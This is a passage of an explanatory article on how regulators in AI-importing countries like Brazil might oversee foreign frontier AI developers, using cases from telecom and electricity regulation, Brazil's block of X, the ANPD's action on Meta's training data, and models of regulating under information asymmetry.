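# Can regulators in technology-importing countries oversee frontier AI built elsewhere?

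## Regulating an industry that is built abroad

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model is a very large program that learns patterns from text, images and other data, and can then write, translate, program or analyse documents without a separate design for each task. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the leading models, and most other countries only use them. A technology-importing country is one that uses frontier AI but has no company that builds it. Brazil is an example and, like many of the others, is a middle-income country. Regulators in these countries have to work out how to oversee a product whose makers, machines and records are mostly abroad.

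Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so the list is not exhaustive, and a notable model is not necessarily a frontier model. Data centres are also concentrated in the United States, which has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country.

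When OpenAI (2026) announced its commercial office in São Paulo in August 2026, it said Brazil was one of the three largest markets for its chatbot ChatGPT, with about 215 million messages a day. Brazil also ranked second in the world by the number of developers who build on OpenAI's models.

### How a foreign model reaches a user in São Paulo

The simplest route is a consumer app. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone has a contract with the company that trained the model. The expense records of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies include an OpenAI invoice from January 2026 for a one-month subscription costing 20 US dollars, payable to a company with a San Francisco address.

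A second route is the programming interface, or API, through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and gets answers. The model stays on servers that the developer owns or rents. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of 95 notable models, according to Stanford HAI.

Many people use a model without knowing it because a local firm has built one into its product. A customer who asks a question in a bank's app may be getting an answer from a model built in San Francisco. In August 2026, BrazilCham, a chamber of commerce site, listed the banks Itaú and Nubank under OpenAI's corporate projects. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had no operation in Brazil at that time and sold there through partners.

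The last route is to download a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then run those models. A hospital in São Paulo, for example, can run a Chinese model on its own machines, and the developer can neither see how the hospital uses it nor take it back. Publishing weights without restrictions on their use was the second most common form of release in 2025.

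In all four cases, it helps to distinguish the developer, which trains the model, from the deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, which puts it to use. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Which of them is responsible for a bad result depends partly on the route. In August 2026, OpenAI filed a compliance plan, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), with the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, the court that runs Brazil's elections. The plan separates a model, which produces the predictions, from a system, which adds the interface, safety filters, monitoring and billing that make the model usable. OpenAI treated ChatGPT as a system within the court's rules. It left applications that other companies build through the API largely outside the plan, saying it does not control what those companies add or change, and wrote that the owners of such applications carry the court's duties for them.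 This is OpenAI's own reading of the rules, and it does not bind any court.

Lawmakers can place duties on the developer of a model or on whoever uses it. Model duties apply to the developer because of what the model can do. For example, a developer may have to check before release whether its model will teach someone to break into another person's computer. Use duties apply to whoever uses the model because of what they use it for. For example, a bank that uses a model to sort loan applications may have to tell rejected customers why they were rejected. The bank would have the same duty if it used a different model, or a clerk with a spreadsheet.

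### What a regulator does and what it needs

A regulatory agency is a public body that oversees an industry using powers granted by the legislature. It makes rules, collects information, inspects and punishes. Anatel, Brazil's telecommunications agency, does all of this for products such as wireless routers. Under the telecommunications law, as quoted in a presentation by ABIIS (2021), an association of health-technology companies, Anatel issues technical standards, and nobody may use equipment that emits radio waves without a certificate that Anatel has issued or accepted. The manufacturer has to declare which of the agency's cybersecurity recommendations a product meets. Anatel then checks products through a market supervision programme. A manufacturer that breaks the rules can be fined or lose its approval.

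To do the same for frontier AI, a regulator in an importing country needs four things: legal reach, information, skill and independence.

Legal reach is the power to give a company an order that it cannot safely ignore. A local company is easy to reach because it has an address, a bank account and directors in the country. OpenAI filed its election plan in the name of a San Francisco company. It told the Brazilian court to make official requests through an online portal, where the court would first need to open an account.

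Information is harder to get, even from a domestic company. Economists use the term information asymmetry when a regulated company knows things about its costs, product or risks that the regulator cannot observe. If an electricity distributor asks for a higher tariff because maintenance has become more expensive, the agency can read the bills but cannot see whether a better-run company would have spent less. With AI, the hidden facts are mostly about behaviour and risk. The developer has watched its model through months of internal tests, while an agency in Brasília sees only the finished service. Developers also disclose less to the public than they used to. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models, and developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95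 notable models of 2025.

An agency also needs skill, which means having people who can understand what it receives and the money to hire and keep them. An office with two lawyers and no engineer can make little use of a thousand pages of test results.

Finally, independence means that the agency can decide against a minister or a powerful company and survive. Statutory protections, such as fixed terms for directors, give an agency formal independence, but its actual independence, meaning how freely it decides in practice, may be much weaker.

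None of the four is easy for a middle-income country. *Regulatory Reform, Development and Distributive Concerns* (Trillas and Staffiero, 2007), a survey of research on infrastructure regulation, repeats a list of obstacles from the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont. In developing countries, audits and enforcement cost more, trained officials are scarcer, and governments find it harder to bind themselves to long contracts. Officials also more often put private interests first, in some countries to the point of corruption. Laffont had telephone and power companies in mind, but none of these obstacles is specific to them.

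### Latin America's telephone and electricity companies

Regulators in poorer countries have dealt with large foreign companies before, and Latin America has the longest and fullest record. Until the 1980s, the region's governments ran nearly all of its telephone and electricity companies. A decade of economic crises then left them short of cash, and lenders made further loans depend on privatisation. Chile was the first to sell its state telephone company, in the late 1980s. About ten years later, private investors owned all or most of the main telephone operator in nearly every country of the region, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The sales had brought governments more than $40 billion.

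Private companies took over electricity distribution almost as fast. According to the World Bank's book *The Impact of Private Sector Participation in Infrastructure* (2008), 3 percent of households bought their power from a private distributor in 1990, all of them in Chile, and more than 60 percent did in 2003. The private share of fixed telephone lines rose from 3 percent to more than 86 percent over the same years.

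Governments used two main methods, sales and concessions. In a sale, the buyer gets the company and its physical assets permanently. In a concession, the state keeps ownership and gives a private company the right to run the service on set terms, usually for 15 to 30 years. The company invests and bears most of the commercial risk, and the state stays more closely involved than after a sale. Governments mostly sold telephone companies. They used both methods for electricity, since in some countries the law or the constitution was an obstacle to selling a public utility.

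How much of this went to foreigners depends on how one counts. The World Bank's book attributes 28 percent of private investment in all infrastructure in the region between 1998 and 2004 to local investors and 12 percent to investors from neighbouring countries, which leaves about 60 percent from outside the region. Companies from industrial countries dominated in energy and were the largest group in telecommunications.

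In *Economic Liberalization and Changes in Corporate Control in Latin America*, de Paula, Ferraz and Iootty (2002) traced who bought state companies of every kind in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico from 1990 to 1999. Half of the 110 billion dollars in sales, 55.7 billion, came from consortia of local and foreign investors, which were common in the largest deals. Domestic investors paid 33 billion, European buyers on their own paid 10 billion, and buyers from the United States and Canada paid 8.9 billion. These earlier figures for foreign buyers look lower, but they leave out what foreign investors paid through consortia.

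In Argentina, the local partners in two such consortia sold out within a decade. The government had split its telephone monopoly, ENTel, in two around 1990. An Italian company (STET), a French one, an American bank and an Argentine business group bought one half. Spain's Telefónica bought the other with a second American bank and a second Argentine group. By the time de Paula and colleagues wrote, Telefónica held 91 percent of its company. Counts made on the day of sale therefore understate how foreign these two companies became. STET also bought half of Bolivia's national telephone company in 1995 for 610 million dollars, according to an ITU list of privatisations.

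Governments created new agencies to accompany the sales. Brazil set up ANEEL for electricity in 1996 and Anatel for telecommunications in 1997. The agencies were meant to hold down prices and enforce service standards in markets with little competition, but also to reassure investors. Investors were exposed because once a company has paid for a power line, the government can force the tariff down, and the company cannot use the line anywhere else.

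Trillas and Staffiero model this problem in two periods. In the first, the company decides how much to invest in lowering its later fixed costs. In the second, the regulator sets the price. A regulator who cares only about consumers will choose the lowest price at which the company breaks even on its second-period costs. Consumers then get the whole saving and the company recovers none of its investment, so a company that expects this does not invest. Investment is efficient when the last dollar invested saves one dollar of later costs, in present value. To reach that level, the state has to commit beforehand to a price that leaves the company a profit in the second period. An agency independent of ministers was meant to make that commitment believable.

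Some twenty countries in the region took on the same task at roughly the same time, with different laws and different agencies. Trillas and Staffiero call it a laboratory for regulatory reform. The results over three decades have been mixed. The World Bank's book, which followed 181 companies from before privatisation to years after it, found clear gains in labour productivity and service quality, and found that the design of the agency affected performance. But according to the ITU, little more than a third of the region's households had a telephone around 2000, and prices had stayed high where the new owners faced no competition. About 12 percent of the private money committed to infrastructure between 1990 and 2004 went into projects that investors later cancelled or that ran into serious trouble.

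The comparison with AI has a limit. Utility regulators spend much of their time on prices and the quality of a service that everyone understands, while people who want oversight of frontier AI worry mainly about harm, including kinds nobody has seen yet. In both cases, though, the agency has to supervise a foreign company that is richer than it is and knows far more about the business.

### Three foreign companies and one regulator

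Foreign distributors, equipment makers and AI developers have different relationships with a national regulator because they differ in what they bring into the country and what they need permission for.

| Company | Where the assets are | Who holds a licence | What an agency can inspect locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-owned electricity distributor | Wires, substations and meters in the country | The local operating company, through its concession or licence | The network, the local company's accounts, records of power cuts |
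| Foreign maker of telephone equipment | Factories and designs abroad; finished products enter the country | No operating licence; each type of product needs approval | The product, in a laboratory before sale and on the market afterwards |
| Foreign AI developer | Weights, training records and research staff mostly abroad; sometimes a local sales office | Nobody, for the model itself; a deployer such as a bank has a licence for its own trade | The model's answers; the deployer's product and records; the weights, if the developer has published them |

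In Brazil, a foreign manufacturer seeking approval for its equipment must have a local representative established under Brazilian law, according to ITU's *Brasil Homologation*, a 2014 account of the procedure. A 2025 presentation to the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, explains that Anatel gives the final approval but leaves the testing to private certification bodies it designates, which work with accredited laboratories. The product may go on sale only after Anatel approves it.

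Brazil has no such procedure for AI models. The Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024, and in November 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would put the ANPD, the data protection agency, in charge of coordinating AI regulation.

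## Making a foreign company answer to a national regulator

An order to a foreign company can fail if the agency lacks any of four things: a law that allows it to give the order, someone in the country who has to receive it, a penalty that costs the company more than obeying would, and a way to cut off the service if the company still refuses.

The law has to cover the conduct as well as the company. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, applies to any company that offers services to people in Brazil or collects their data there, wherever its head office is. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, can therefore give a Californian company orders about personal data. But it could not use the LGPD to make that company test whether its model helps people break into computers, because that does not concern personal data. Two decrees of 20 May 2026 gave the agency new powers to make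 rules, supervise and punish, according to ANPD (2026), but Brazil still has no general law on AI.

If nobody in the country can receive the order, a court has to send it abroad by letter rogatory, a formal request from one country's courts to another's. The difficulties of this procedure often make a lawsuit unworkable, according to a legal commentary that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes quotes in a vote (Moraes, 2024). The LGPD lets the ANPD avoid this problem by notifying a foreign company through whoever runs its branch or office in Brazil, but only if the company has one.

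A fine matters only if the agency can collect it. US courts generally do not enforce other governments' fines, so a Brazilian agency that fines an American company depends on the company having money in Brazil or wanting to keep doing business there. Internet providers can cut off a service that reaches users through a website or an API, but they cannot block a model file that a customer has already downloaded.

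### Why wires give a regulator a hold

A cost is sunk when the company cannot get the money back by leaving. Suppose a foreign distributor has spent R$1 billion on cables and substations that would fetch R$100 million as scrap, and it earns R$150 million a year after running costs. The agency then orders it to trim trees and hire repair crews, which costs R$90 million a year and reduces its earnings to R$60 million. The company would never have built the network for that return, but leaving would mean giving up R$60 million a year for a single payment of R$100 million, so it stays and obeys. It could sell the business instead, but a buyer would pay less for a network with heavier duties.

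A regulator can demand a good deal from a company whose property in the country can't be moved, as long as its demands don't scare off the next investment. Investors in the 1990s worried about this leverage as a risk to them.

An AI developer has sunk costs too, often enormous ones, but they are abroad. It spent the money on research and on training a model that serves every country, and a Brazilian agency can seize none of that. If the developer leaves Brazil, it can use the computers that served Brazilian users to serve someone else the next day. It loses only the profit it would have made from Brazilian customers. That may be a lot of money for OpenAI, which counts Brazil among its three largest markets, but close to nothing for a developer with few customers there.

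### Anatel stops the sale of mobile lines

On 18 July 2012, after two years of worsening mobile service, Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, ordered three of the country's largest operators to stop selling new lines from 23 July. The three were TIM, controlled by Telecom Italia; Claro, part of Mexico's América Móvil; and Oi, which was mostly Brazilian-owned. *Regulator suspends sales by three phone operators* (Craide, 2012) reports that the ban covered TIM in 18 states and the Federal District, Oi in five states and Claro in three. Each company had 30 days to present an investment plan and risked a fine of R$200,000 a day (then about US$100,000) if it kept selling new lines where it was banned.

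TIM argued in court that Anatel had no power to stop its sales, had given it no hearing, and should have left the choice of operator to customers, who could switch if they were unhappy. It also said that defying the order for a month would cost it about R$114 million. That figure equals a fine of R$200,000 a day for 30 days, if charged separately in each of TIM's 19 territories.

The judge, Queiroz (2012), refused to lift the ban. In his view, the telecommunications law and Anatel's own rules allowed urgent measures before a hearing, so long as the company could defend itself afterwards. He wrote that a fine would not have worked, because earlier fines had brought no practical results and another would not have relieved an overloaded network. He also noted that Anatel had limited the damage by suspending only one operator in each state, which left customers at least three other large ones,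 and by letting existing customers keep their service. But he warned that the ban could not go on indefinitely, since the rules capped a suspension imposed as a punishment at 30 days.

Queiroz's reasoning is hard to apply to AI. He relied on the constitution, which makes telecommunications a public service, and contrasted telecommunications with selling cars or household appliances, where the state may intervene much less. A company that sells access to an AI model in Brazil is more like a car dealer, and it has no licence that an agency could suspend.

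The operators delivered their plans on time, and Anatel let them sell again in early August (Converge Digest, *Brazil’s Telecom Regulator Lifts Ban on New Mobile Sales*, 2012). Anatel's *Qualidade dos Serviços de Telecomunicações* (2013), a presentation to the Senate, put the six mobile operators' combined investment commitments up to 2014 at R$30.4 billion, with TIM's the largest at R$9.5 billion. Some of this spending would probably have happened anyway because the market was growing so fast.

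Between August 2012 and July 2013, the rate at which customers complained to Anatel about the network fell by 39 percent at TIM and by 14 percent at both Claro and Oi. It rose by 3 percent at Vivo, which Anatel had not suspended. This suggests that the ban helped, although Vivo had far fewer complaints to begin with and TIM may partly have been recovering from an unusually bad year.

The network measurements were less encouraging. *Telefonia Móvel*, by Anatel's president (Rezende, 2014), reports that 96.87 percent of attempts to reach the voice network succeeded in August 2012, rising to 97.38 percent in October 2013. Over the same months, the share of dropped calls also rose, from 0.77 to 1.12 percent. Attempts to connect to mobile data succeeded slightly less often, though established data connections failed less. Anatel reviewed the operators' plans every quarter and kept open the threat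 of new suspensions. The ban clearly got the operators to make plans and promise money, but the evidence that calls improved is mixed.

### Enel and the São Paulo blackouts

The electricity agency, ANEEL, has had a harder time with Enel, the Italian company that distributes power in greater São Paulo. The state privatised the network in 1998, and Enel bought it from the American company AES in 2018. ANEEL fined Enel R$165.8 million in February 2024 over a blackout the previous November, and Enel contested the fine in court.

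On 10 December 2025 a storm with winds of up to 98 km/h cut power to about 2.2 million homes and businesses. About 1.4 million homes still had no power the next morning (Macia, 2026, *Aneel adia julgamento da Enel com dois votos pelo fim da concessão*). Four days later, Enel's map still showed outages in 24 municipalities. A state business federation estimated that shops, hotels and other services lost R$1.54 billion, more than nine times the 2024 fine.

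ANEEL then opened proceedings to end the concession for breach of its terms. Enel appealed, saying it had carried out its recovery plan (Erlich, *Aneel analisa recurso da Enel e decide se segue com processo*, 2026). On 11 August 2026 the directors rejected the appeal, finding that the company had not overcome the reasons for opening the case (Jornal de Brasília, *Aneel rejeita recurso da Enel e mantém processo que pode cassar concessão*, 2026). In its final defence ten days later, Enel disputed the agency's criteria, pointed to better service indicators and asked for an alternative to losing the contract.

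By 17 November, four of the five directors had voted to recommend termination. Wentz (2026), in *SP*, reported that one director then asked for more time to study the case, which suspended the judgment. The agency can only recommend termination, but the Ministry of Mines and Energy decides, and Enel can still appeal. Enel would be the first distributor to lose its contract in 30 years of concessions, according to Elias (2026), in *Enel pode ser a primeira distribuidora a ter o contrato cancelado*.

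It is hard to say how much the case has changed what Enel does. The company describes a recovery plan and better indicators, but it is defending its own licence, and the directors were not persuaded. A fine that it could contest for years did not prevent the poor response of December 2025. Termination is a much more serious threat, but it is slow and difficult to carry out because Brazil's concessions law requires the state to compensate the company for investment it has not yet recovered, less fines and damages, and someone else has to take over the service. The wires will at least stay in São Paulo whoever runs them, whereas an AI developer that leaves a country takes its model with it.

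### How the Supreme Court blocked X

The social network X had no such property in Brazil. In 2024 the Supreme Court was investigating people who used X to attack the courts and the elections, and Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the company to block some accounts. X refused and called the orders censorship. On 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened its legal representative with prison and that it wanted to protect its staff. It said the service would remain available to Brazilians.

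Brazil's civil code requires a foreign company with permission to operate in the country to keep a representative there who can receive lawsuits and settle any matter. X had long had a Brazilian company but, according to Moraes, that company had stated that neither it nor its representative could interfere in the running of the platform or decide whether to obey an order, which was up to the operators abroad. A local office that sells advertising can receive court papers, but it may have nobody who can carry out the orders in them.

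X's Brazilian company had a registered capital of R$509 million, but the money the court froze did not cover the daily fines. Moraes then made Starlink, the satellite internet business of X's owner Elon Musk, jointly liable and froze its accounts too. Unlike X, Starlink had a lot to lose in Brazil. Its parent company, SpaceX, had Anatel's permission to operate its satellites over Brazil until March 2027, and the telecommunications law had required it to appoint a Brazilian company as its representative. Holding Starlink liable is open to objection because it is a separate business with other shareholders and had not hosted any of the disputed accounts. Few AI developers will have a sister company with a Brazilian licence that a court could target in this way.

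On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a representative, and the next evening X said it would not (Fernandes, 2024). On 30 August Moraes ordered the suspension of the whole service until X had obeyed the earlier orders, paid its fines and named a representative (quoted in Zanin, 2024). Anatel's president had to ensure that the order was carried out (Rediff, 2024). Anatel regulates Brazil's internet providers, which have cables and licences in the country, but it has no authority over what people post. Moraes also told Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, but suspended that part of the decision the same day.

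X gave in after a little over five weeks. It blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid about 5.2 million dollars in fines, and the court restored the service on 8 October. In a shorter dispute in 2022, the Supreme Court suspended the messaging app Telegram because it had no representative and lifted the suspension once it named one, according to Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site. Both companies had refused or ignored orders for some time and complied once the court moved against the service itself. The orders in both cases came from the country's highest court, and an ordinary agency could not count on having the same powers or acting as quickly.

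### The ANPD and Meta's training data

The ANPD's case against Meta is closer to AI oversight because it concerned how a developer trains its model. On 26 June 2024 a new Meta privacy policy took effect, allowing the company to train generative AI on users' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD ordered it to stop immediately. Meta had five working days to prove compliance and faced a fine of R$50,000 (about 9,000 US dollars) for each day it failed to comply, Congresso em Foco reported.

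The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* details the agency's four objections. Meta relied on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent, although the posts might reveal people's religion, politics or sexuality. It had not told Brazilian users about the change, while Europeans had received emails and notifications. Brazilians who wanted to refuse had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Meta also lacked proper safeguards for children's data.

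Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the agency kept the suspension, because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence, but allowed it five more working days. Meta then submitted a compliance plan, and on 30 August the agency lifted the suspension for adults' data. Under the plan, Meta had to notify users at least 30 days before using their data and offer an easier way to refuse, including for people with no Meta account. It also promised to replace identifying details before training and to guard against re-identification. The ban on using data from people under 18 and the wider investigation both continued. Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

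So within two months a data protection agency had changed how one of the world's largest AI developers handled Brazilians' data. The fine can hardly explain this, since a full year of noncompliance at R$50,000 a day would have come to R$18.25 million, or about 18 centavos for each of Facebook's 102 million active users in Brazil. More likely, Meta complied because doing so required little of it. It had already built the notices for Europe, and it could resume training on most of the data as soon as the agency approved the plan. Meta also has offices and a large advertising business in Brazil, which a developer that only sells access to a model may not have.

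The agency could check Meta's notices and forms directly, but not its training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it remained unclear whether Meta had used Brazilian posts before the suspension and, if so, what would happen to that data.

### South Korea requires a representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies with no address or office in the country to appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty applies to a company that passes any one of several thresholds, including total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year (about 700 million US dollars), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, and an average of one million Korean users a day.

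The representative must have an address in Korea. It submits the company's reports on its safety measures and deals with the ministry on whether a product counts as "high-impact", a category that carries extra duties. If the representative fails to carry out these tasks, the law treats the failure as the company's own. This addresses one weakness in the X case, because the company cannot avoid blame by pointing to a powerless local office.

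The penalty is weak, however. A company that doesn't appoint a representative risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), and the government has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 30 million won is 0.003 percent of annual revenue. Most companies that value the Korean market will probably appoint a representative anyway, because doing so is cheap. The rule gives the ministry a representative to send orders to, but it does not increase the penalty for ignoring them.

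A serious argument against requiring foreign companies to have a local representative, which X made when it closed its office, is that the authorities can threaten that person. A government can use a representative to silence critics as easily as to enforce a safety rule. A law can reduce this danger by making the company, not the representative, liable for the company's decisions.

### When a fine or a block changes the choice

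The LGPD caps a fine at 2 percent of the company's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes, or R$50 million per infraction, whichever is lower. Daily fines count towards the same limit. An imaginary developer has R$1 billion in annual revenue from Brazil and makes R$300 million in annual profit there before the cost of complying. The largest fine it could face is R$20 million, or 2 percent of its revenue. This example assumes that the agency finds one infraction a year and that the company cares only about money.

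If the fine is certain, the company obeys when obeying costs less than R$20 million a year. That threshold rises to R$300 million if internet providers can block the service for as long as the company refuses. If obeying costs more than that, the company does better to leave Brazil.

| Assumed yearly cost of complying | Example of a duty | Certain fine of R$20 million | Certain block costing R$300 million a year |
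|---|---|---|---|
| R$5 million | Notify users and keep a representative | Company complies | Company complies |
| R$60 million | Run separate safety tests and filters for Brazil | Company pays the fine | Company complies |
| R$400 million | Maintain a separately trained model for Brazil | Company pays the fine | Company leaves |

Penalties are rarely certain. If the company sees a one-in-five chance of paying the fine, its expected cost is only R$4 million, which is less than the R$5 million cost of complying with the first duty. A one-in-five chance of a year-long block has an expected cost of R$60 million, the same as the cost of complying with the second duty. A modest but believable threat to block the service can therefore give the company a stronger reason to comply than the largest fine the law allows.

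The fine also becomes a weaker deterrent as the company grows. Once Brazilian revenue passes R$2.5 billion, 2 percent of it exceeds the R$50 million ceiling. A developer with R$10 billion in revenue would pay at most 0.5 percent of it, and complying might well cost more. An agency that found several infractions could add the fines together, and bad publicity may do the company more harm than any fine. But the company may also expect thirty other countries to demand the same thing if it gives way in Brazil, which would give it another reason to resist.

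The LGPD does give the ANPD stronger sanctions. The agency can suspend the processing of personal data for up to six months, extendable once, or prohibit it, but only after imposing a milder sanction in the same case. A chatbot can hardly work without its users' data, so a prohibition would come close to blocking it. If the company refused to comply, the agency would still need someone to enforce the prohibition.

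### Where the hold gives way

A block also hurts the people who use the service. When Brazil blocked X, many users could move elsewhere, and *A Blue Start* (2025), a study of the rival network Bluesky, found a jump in new accounts at the time of the ban. People who chat with an AI model can switch nearly as easily. But a bank that has built its customer service on one company's API would need more than a day to switch, because it has to test and adjust its product for another model. If many hospitals and banks depend on the same developer, the regulator will hesitate to cut it off, and the developer will know that. Anatel's approach in 2012 suggests a milder measure. An agency with the power to do so could stop a developer from signing new customers in Brazil while existing customers keep their service and have time to prepare an alternative.

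A company can also withdraw first. TRPlane reported that Meta temporarily halted the launch of its AI assistant in Brazil after the ANPD's order. In 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in the country. It restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. A threat to leave is most convincing from a company that earns little in the country. A company with a large and profitable market there is mostly bargaining when it threatens to leave, unless its home government backs it with trade measures.

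Users can get round a block with a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. On the first working day after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy, the share of Google searches about VPNs there rose by an estimated 52.2 percentage points, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Over that week, the number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, rose by about 9.4 percentage points. Nigerians also got round a block after their government banned Twitter (now X) in June 2021. The ban lasted until January 2022, when the company and the government reached an agreement, according to *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024).

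Brazil tried to deter people from evading its block on X with a fine of R$50,000 for anyone who used a VPN to reach the site. A company's technical choices can also weaken a block. On 18 September 2024 many Brazilians could open X again because it had moved its traffic to the servers of Cloudflare, an American network company. Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, needed Cloudflare's help to restore the block.

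How much evasion matters depends on what the block is for. A block that some users evade may still put enough pressure on the company, because advertisers leave and banks won't run their customer service through a VPN. But it won't keep a dangerous capability away from people who want to misuse it, since they are the most willing to go to the trouble of evading it.

An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, so a regulator has no service to block. It could order the developer to remove the file from its website, but existing copies would still work and people could pass them on. A developer that gives its model away may also earn nothing in Brazil, in which case a fine set as a percentage of its Brazilian revenue would be zero and a block would cost it no profit.

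The agency can still act against organisations that use a model whose weights a foreign developer has already published. It can reach a hospital, which has an address and a licence, and it can issue orders to a local data centre that rents out computers to run the model, as it can to any other company. It has no practical way to enforce an order against people who run the model privately at home, and the developer can now do little to restrict access.

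## How telephone and electricity regulators learned what companies knew

An agency that can make a company obey still has to know what to order. For telephone and electricity agencies, the most important decision was usually what price the company could charge, and the right price depended on costs that the company knew far better than the agency did.

### What it costs not to know

Suppose a company's cost of supplying a unit of electricity is either 10 or 14. The company knows which, but the regulator knows only that both are equally likely. If the regulator sets the price at 10, a high-cost company would go bankrupt. A price of 14 keeps the service running in either case, but gives a low-cost company a profit of 4 on every unit. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the company earns it only while the regulator doesn't know its costs.

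Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best a regulator can do. Their regulator asks the company to report its cost and attaches a different contract to each answer. A contract has a price and a fixed payment, which may go to the company or come from it. With only two possible costs, a company that reports the low cost, c_L, has to charge exactly c_L. A company that reports the high cost, c_H, charges

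p_H = c_H + (1 − a) × (v / (1 − v)) × (c_H − c_L)

Here p_H is the price for a high-cost company and v is the probability that the cost is low. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much the regulator values one unit of company profit relative to one unit of consumers' money. With a low cost c_L = 10, a high cost c_H = 14, v = 0.5 and a = 0.5, p_H is 14 + 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 16.

Charging customers 16 for something that costs at most 14 makes lying less profitable. A low-cost company that pretends to have high costs gains 4 on each unit it sells, so it gains less if the higher price in the "high-cost" contract reduces its sales. The regulator has to pay a low-cost company at least that gain to make it tell the truth. If customers buy 30 − p units at price p, the figures are as follows.

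| Price after a high-cost report | Units sold at that price | Payment that keeps a low-cost company honest | Benefit lost if the cost really is high | Expected net gain over a price of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 14 | 56 | 2 | 1 |
| 17 | 13 | 52 | 4.5 | 0.75 |

Raising the high-cost company's price from 14 to 16 cuts the payment to a low-cost company by 8. The regulator values each unit moved from profit to consumers at 0.5 and expects to make the payment half the time, so the saving is worth 2. But some customers of a high-cost company, who would have paid more than 14 but less than 16, now go without. That loss is 2 and also happens half the time, so the expected loss is 1. A regulator that cared equally about profits and consumers (a = 1) would leave the price at 14, because it would see no gain in moving money from one to the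 other.

Few agencies can pay a power company a fixed sum or charge it one. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs* (2022) proves that, when such payments are impossible, a simple price cap is the best available policy under a range of conditions. With or without such payments, a low-cost company keeps some of its rent. An agency can reduce that rent further by learning more about the company's costs, or by using a price formula that depends less on what the company reports.

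### Accounts in the regulator's format

Regulatory accounts are a separate set of books that a company keeps in a format the agency prescribes. Companies write their ordinary accounts for shareholders and tax authorities, and two distributors may record the same repair in different ways. In regulatory accounts, companies enter their costs, sales and assets under standard headings, so the agency can compare the figures between years and between companies. ANEEL has an accounting manual for Brazil's whole electricity sector. In Britain, water companies had to send their regulator a standard set of data every July. Gómez-Lobo (2003), in *Determinación de la eficiencia operativa en la regulación de monopolios naturales*, notes that this made it easier to remove unusual expenses before judging whether a company was efficient.

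Even with standard headings, a company can put a cost under the wrong one. A telephone company may have a monopoly on local lines but face competition in data services. If its tariff for local lines follows its costs, it gains by charging the whole salary of an engineer who works on both to the local lines. *Regulation of Telecom in Developing Countries* (Galal and Nauriyal, 1995) lists this among the standard objections to setting prices from a company's own costs.

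Companies can also choose when to report high costs. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, tracked the reported costs of Chilean electricity distributors as a share of revenue. Costs fell strongly overall, but from 1989 the reductions partly reversed every four years, when the regulator was reviewing tariffs. Stock market evidence makes it less likely that this timing was a coincidence of investment cycles. In ordinary years, a distributor's share price suffered when it reported unexpectedly high costs, but during a review such reports raised the return on its shares, apparently because investors thought that high costs would bring a higher tariff. The effect weakened over time.

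Chile was slow to separate electricity distributors' regulated business from their other activities. In *Ley corta de distribución* (2019), a presentation of a planned reform, the Ministerio de Energía admitted that the state had no mechanism for monitoring the companies' real returns. The state did check the industry's overall return, but it used information the companies supplied for setting tariffs, which did not reflect their actual performance. The resulting law, *Ley Núm. 21.194* (Diario Oficial, 2019), made distributors give up all other lines of business, but let electricity cooperatives keep theirs if they kept separate accounts for distribution.

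Even a complete set of figures is of little use to a regulator if nobody checks it against invoices and equipment. In late 2025 Chile's energy regulator had the national grid coordinator examine what transmission companies had reported about their assets between 2020 and 2023. Almost all the material reviewed lacked sufficient backing, according to the regional broadcaster TVR. The tariff depends directly on the value of those assets, and the energy minister conceded that customers might have been overcharged in ways not yet discovered.

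### Chile's imaginary company

Chile tried to avoid the problem by not basing tariffs on the real company's costs. Since the early 1980s, its regulators have designed a fictitious company that serves the same customers at the lowest possible cost, and have set the tariff that would just keep that company in business. If the real company costs more to run, its owners bear the difference.

Bustos and Galetovic (2001) explain in *Regulación por empresa eficiente* why the method suited Chile at the time. The state owned the telephone and power companies, earlier governments had held prices below cost, and the ministries had no engineers who could supervise the companies. A detailed law containing a formula left politicians little to decide, and its designers hoped it would work even if the companies' technicians refused to cooperate.

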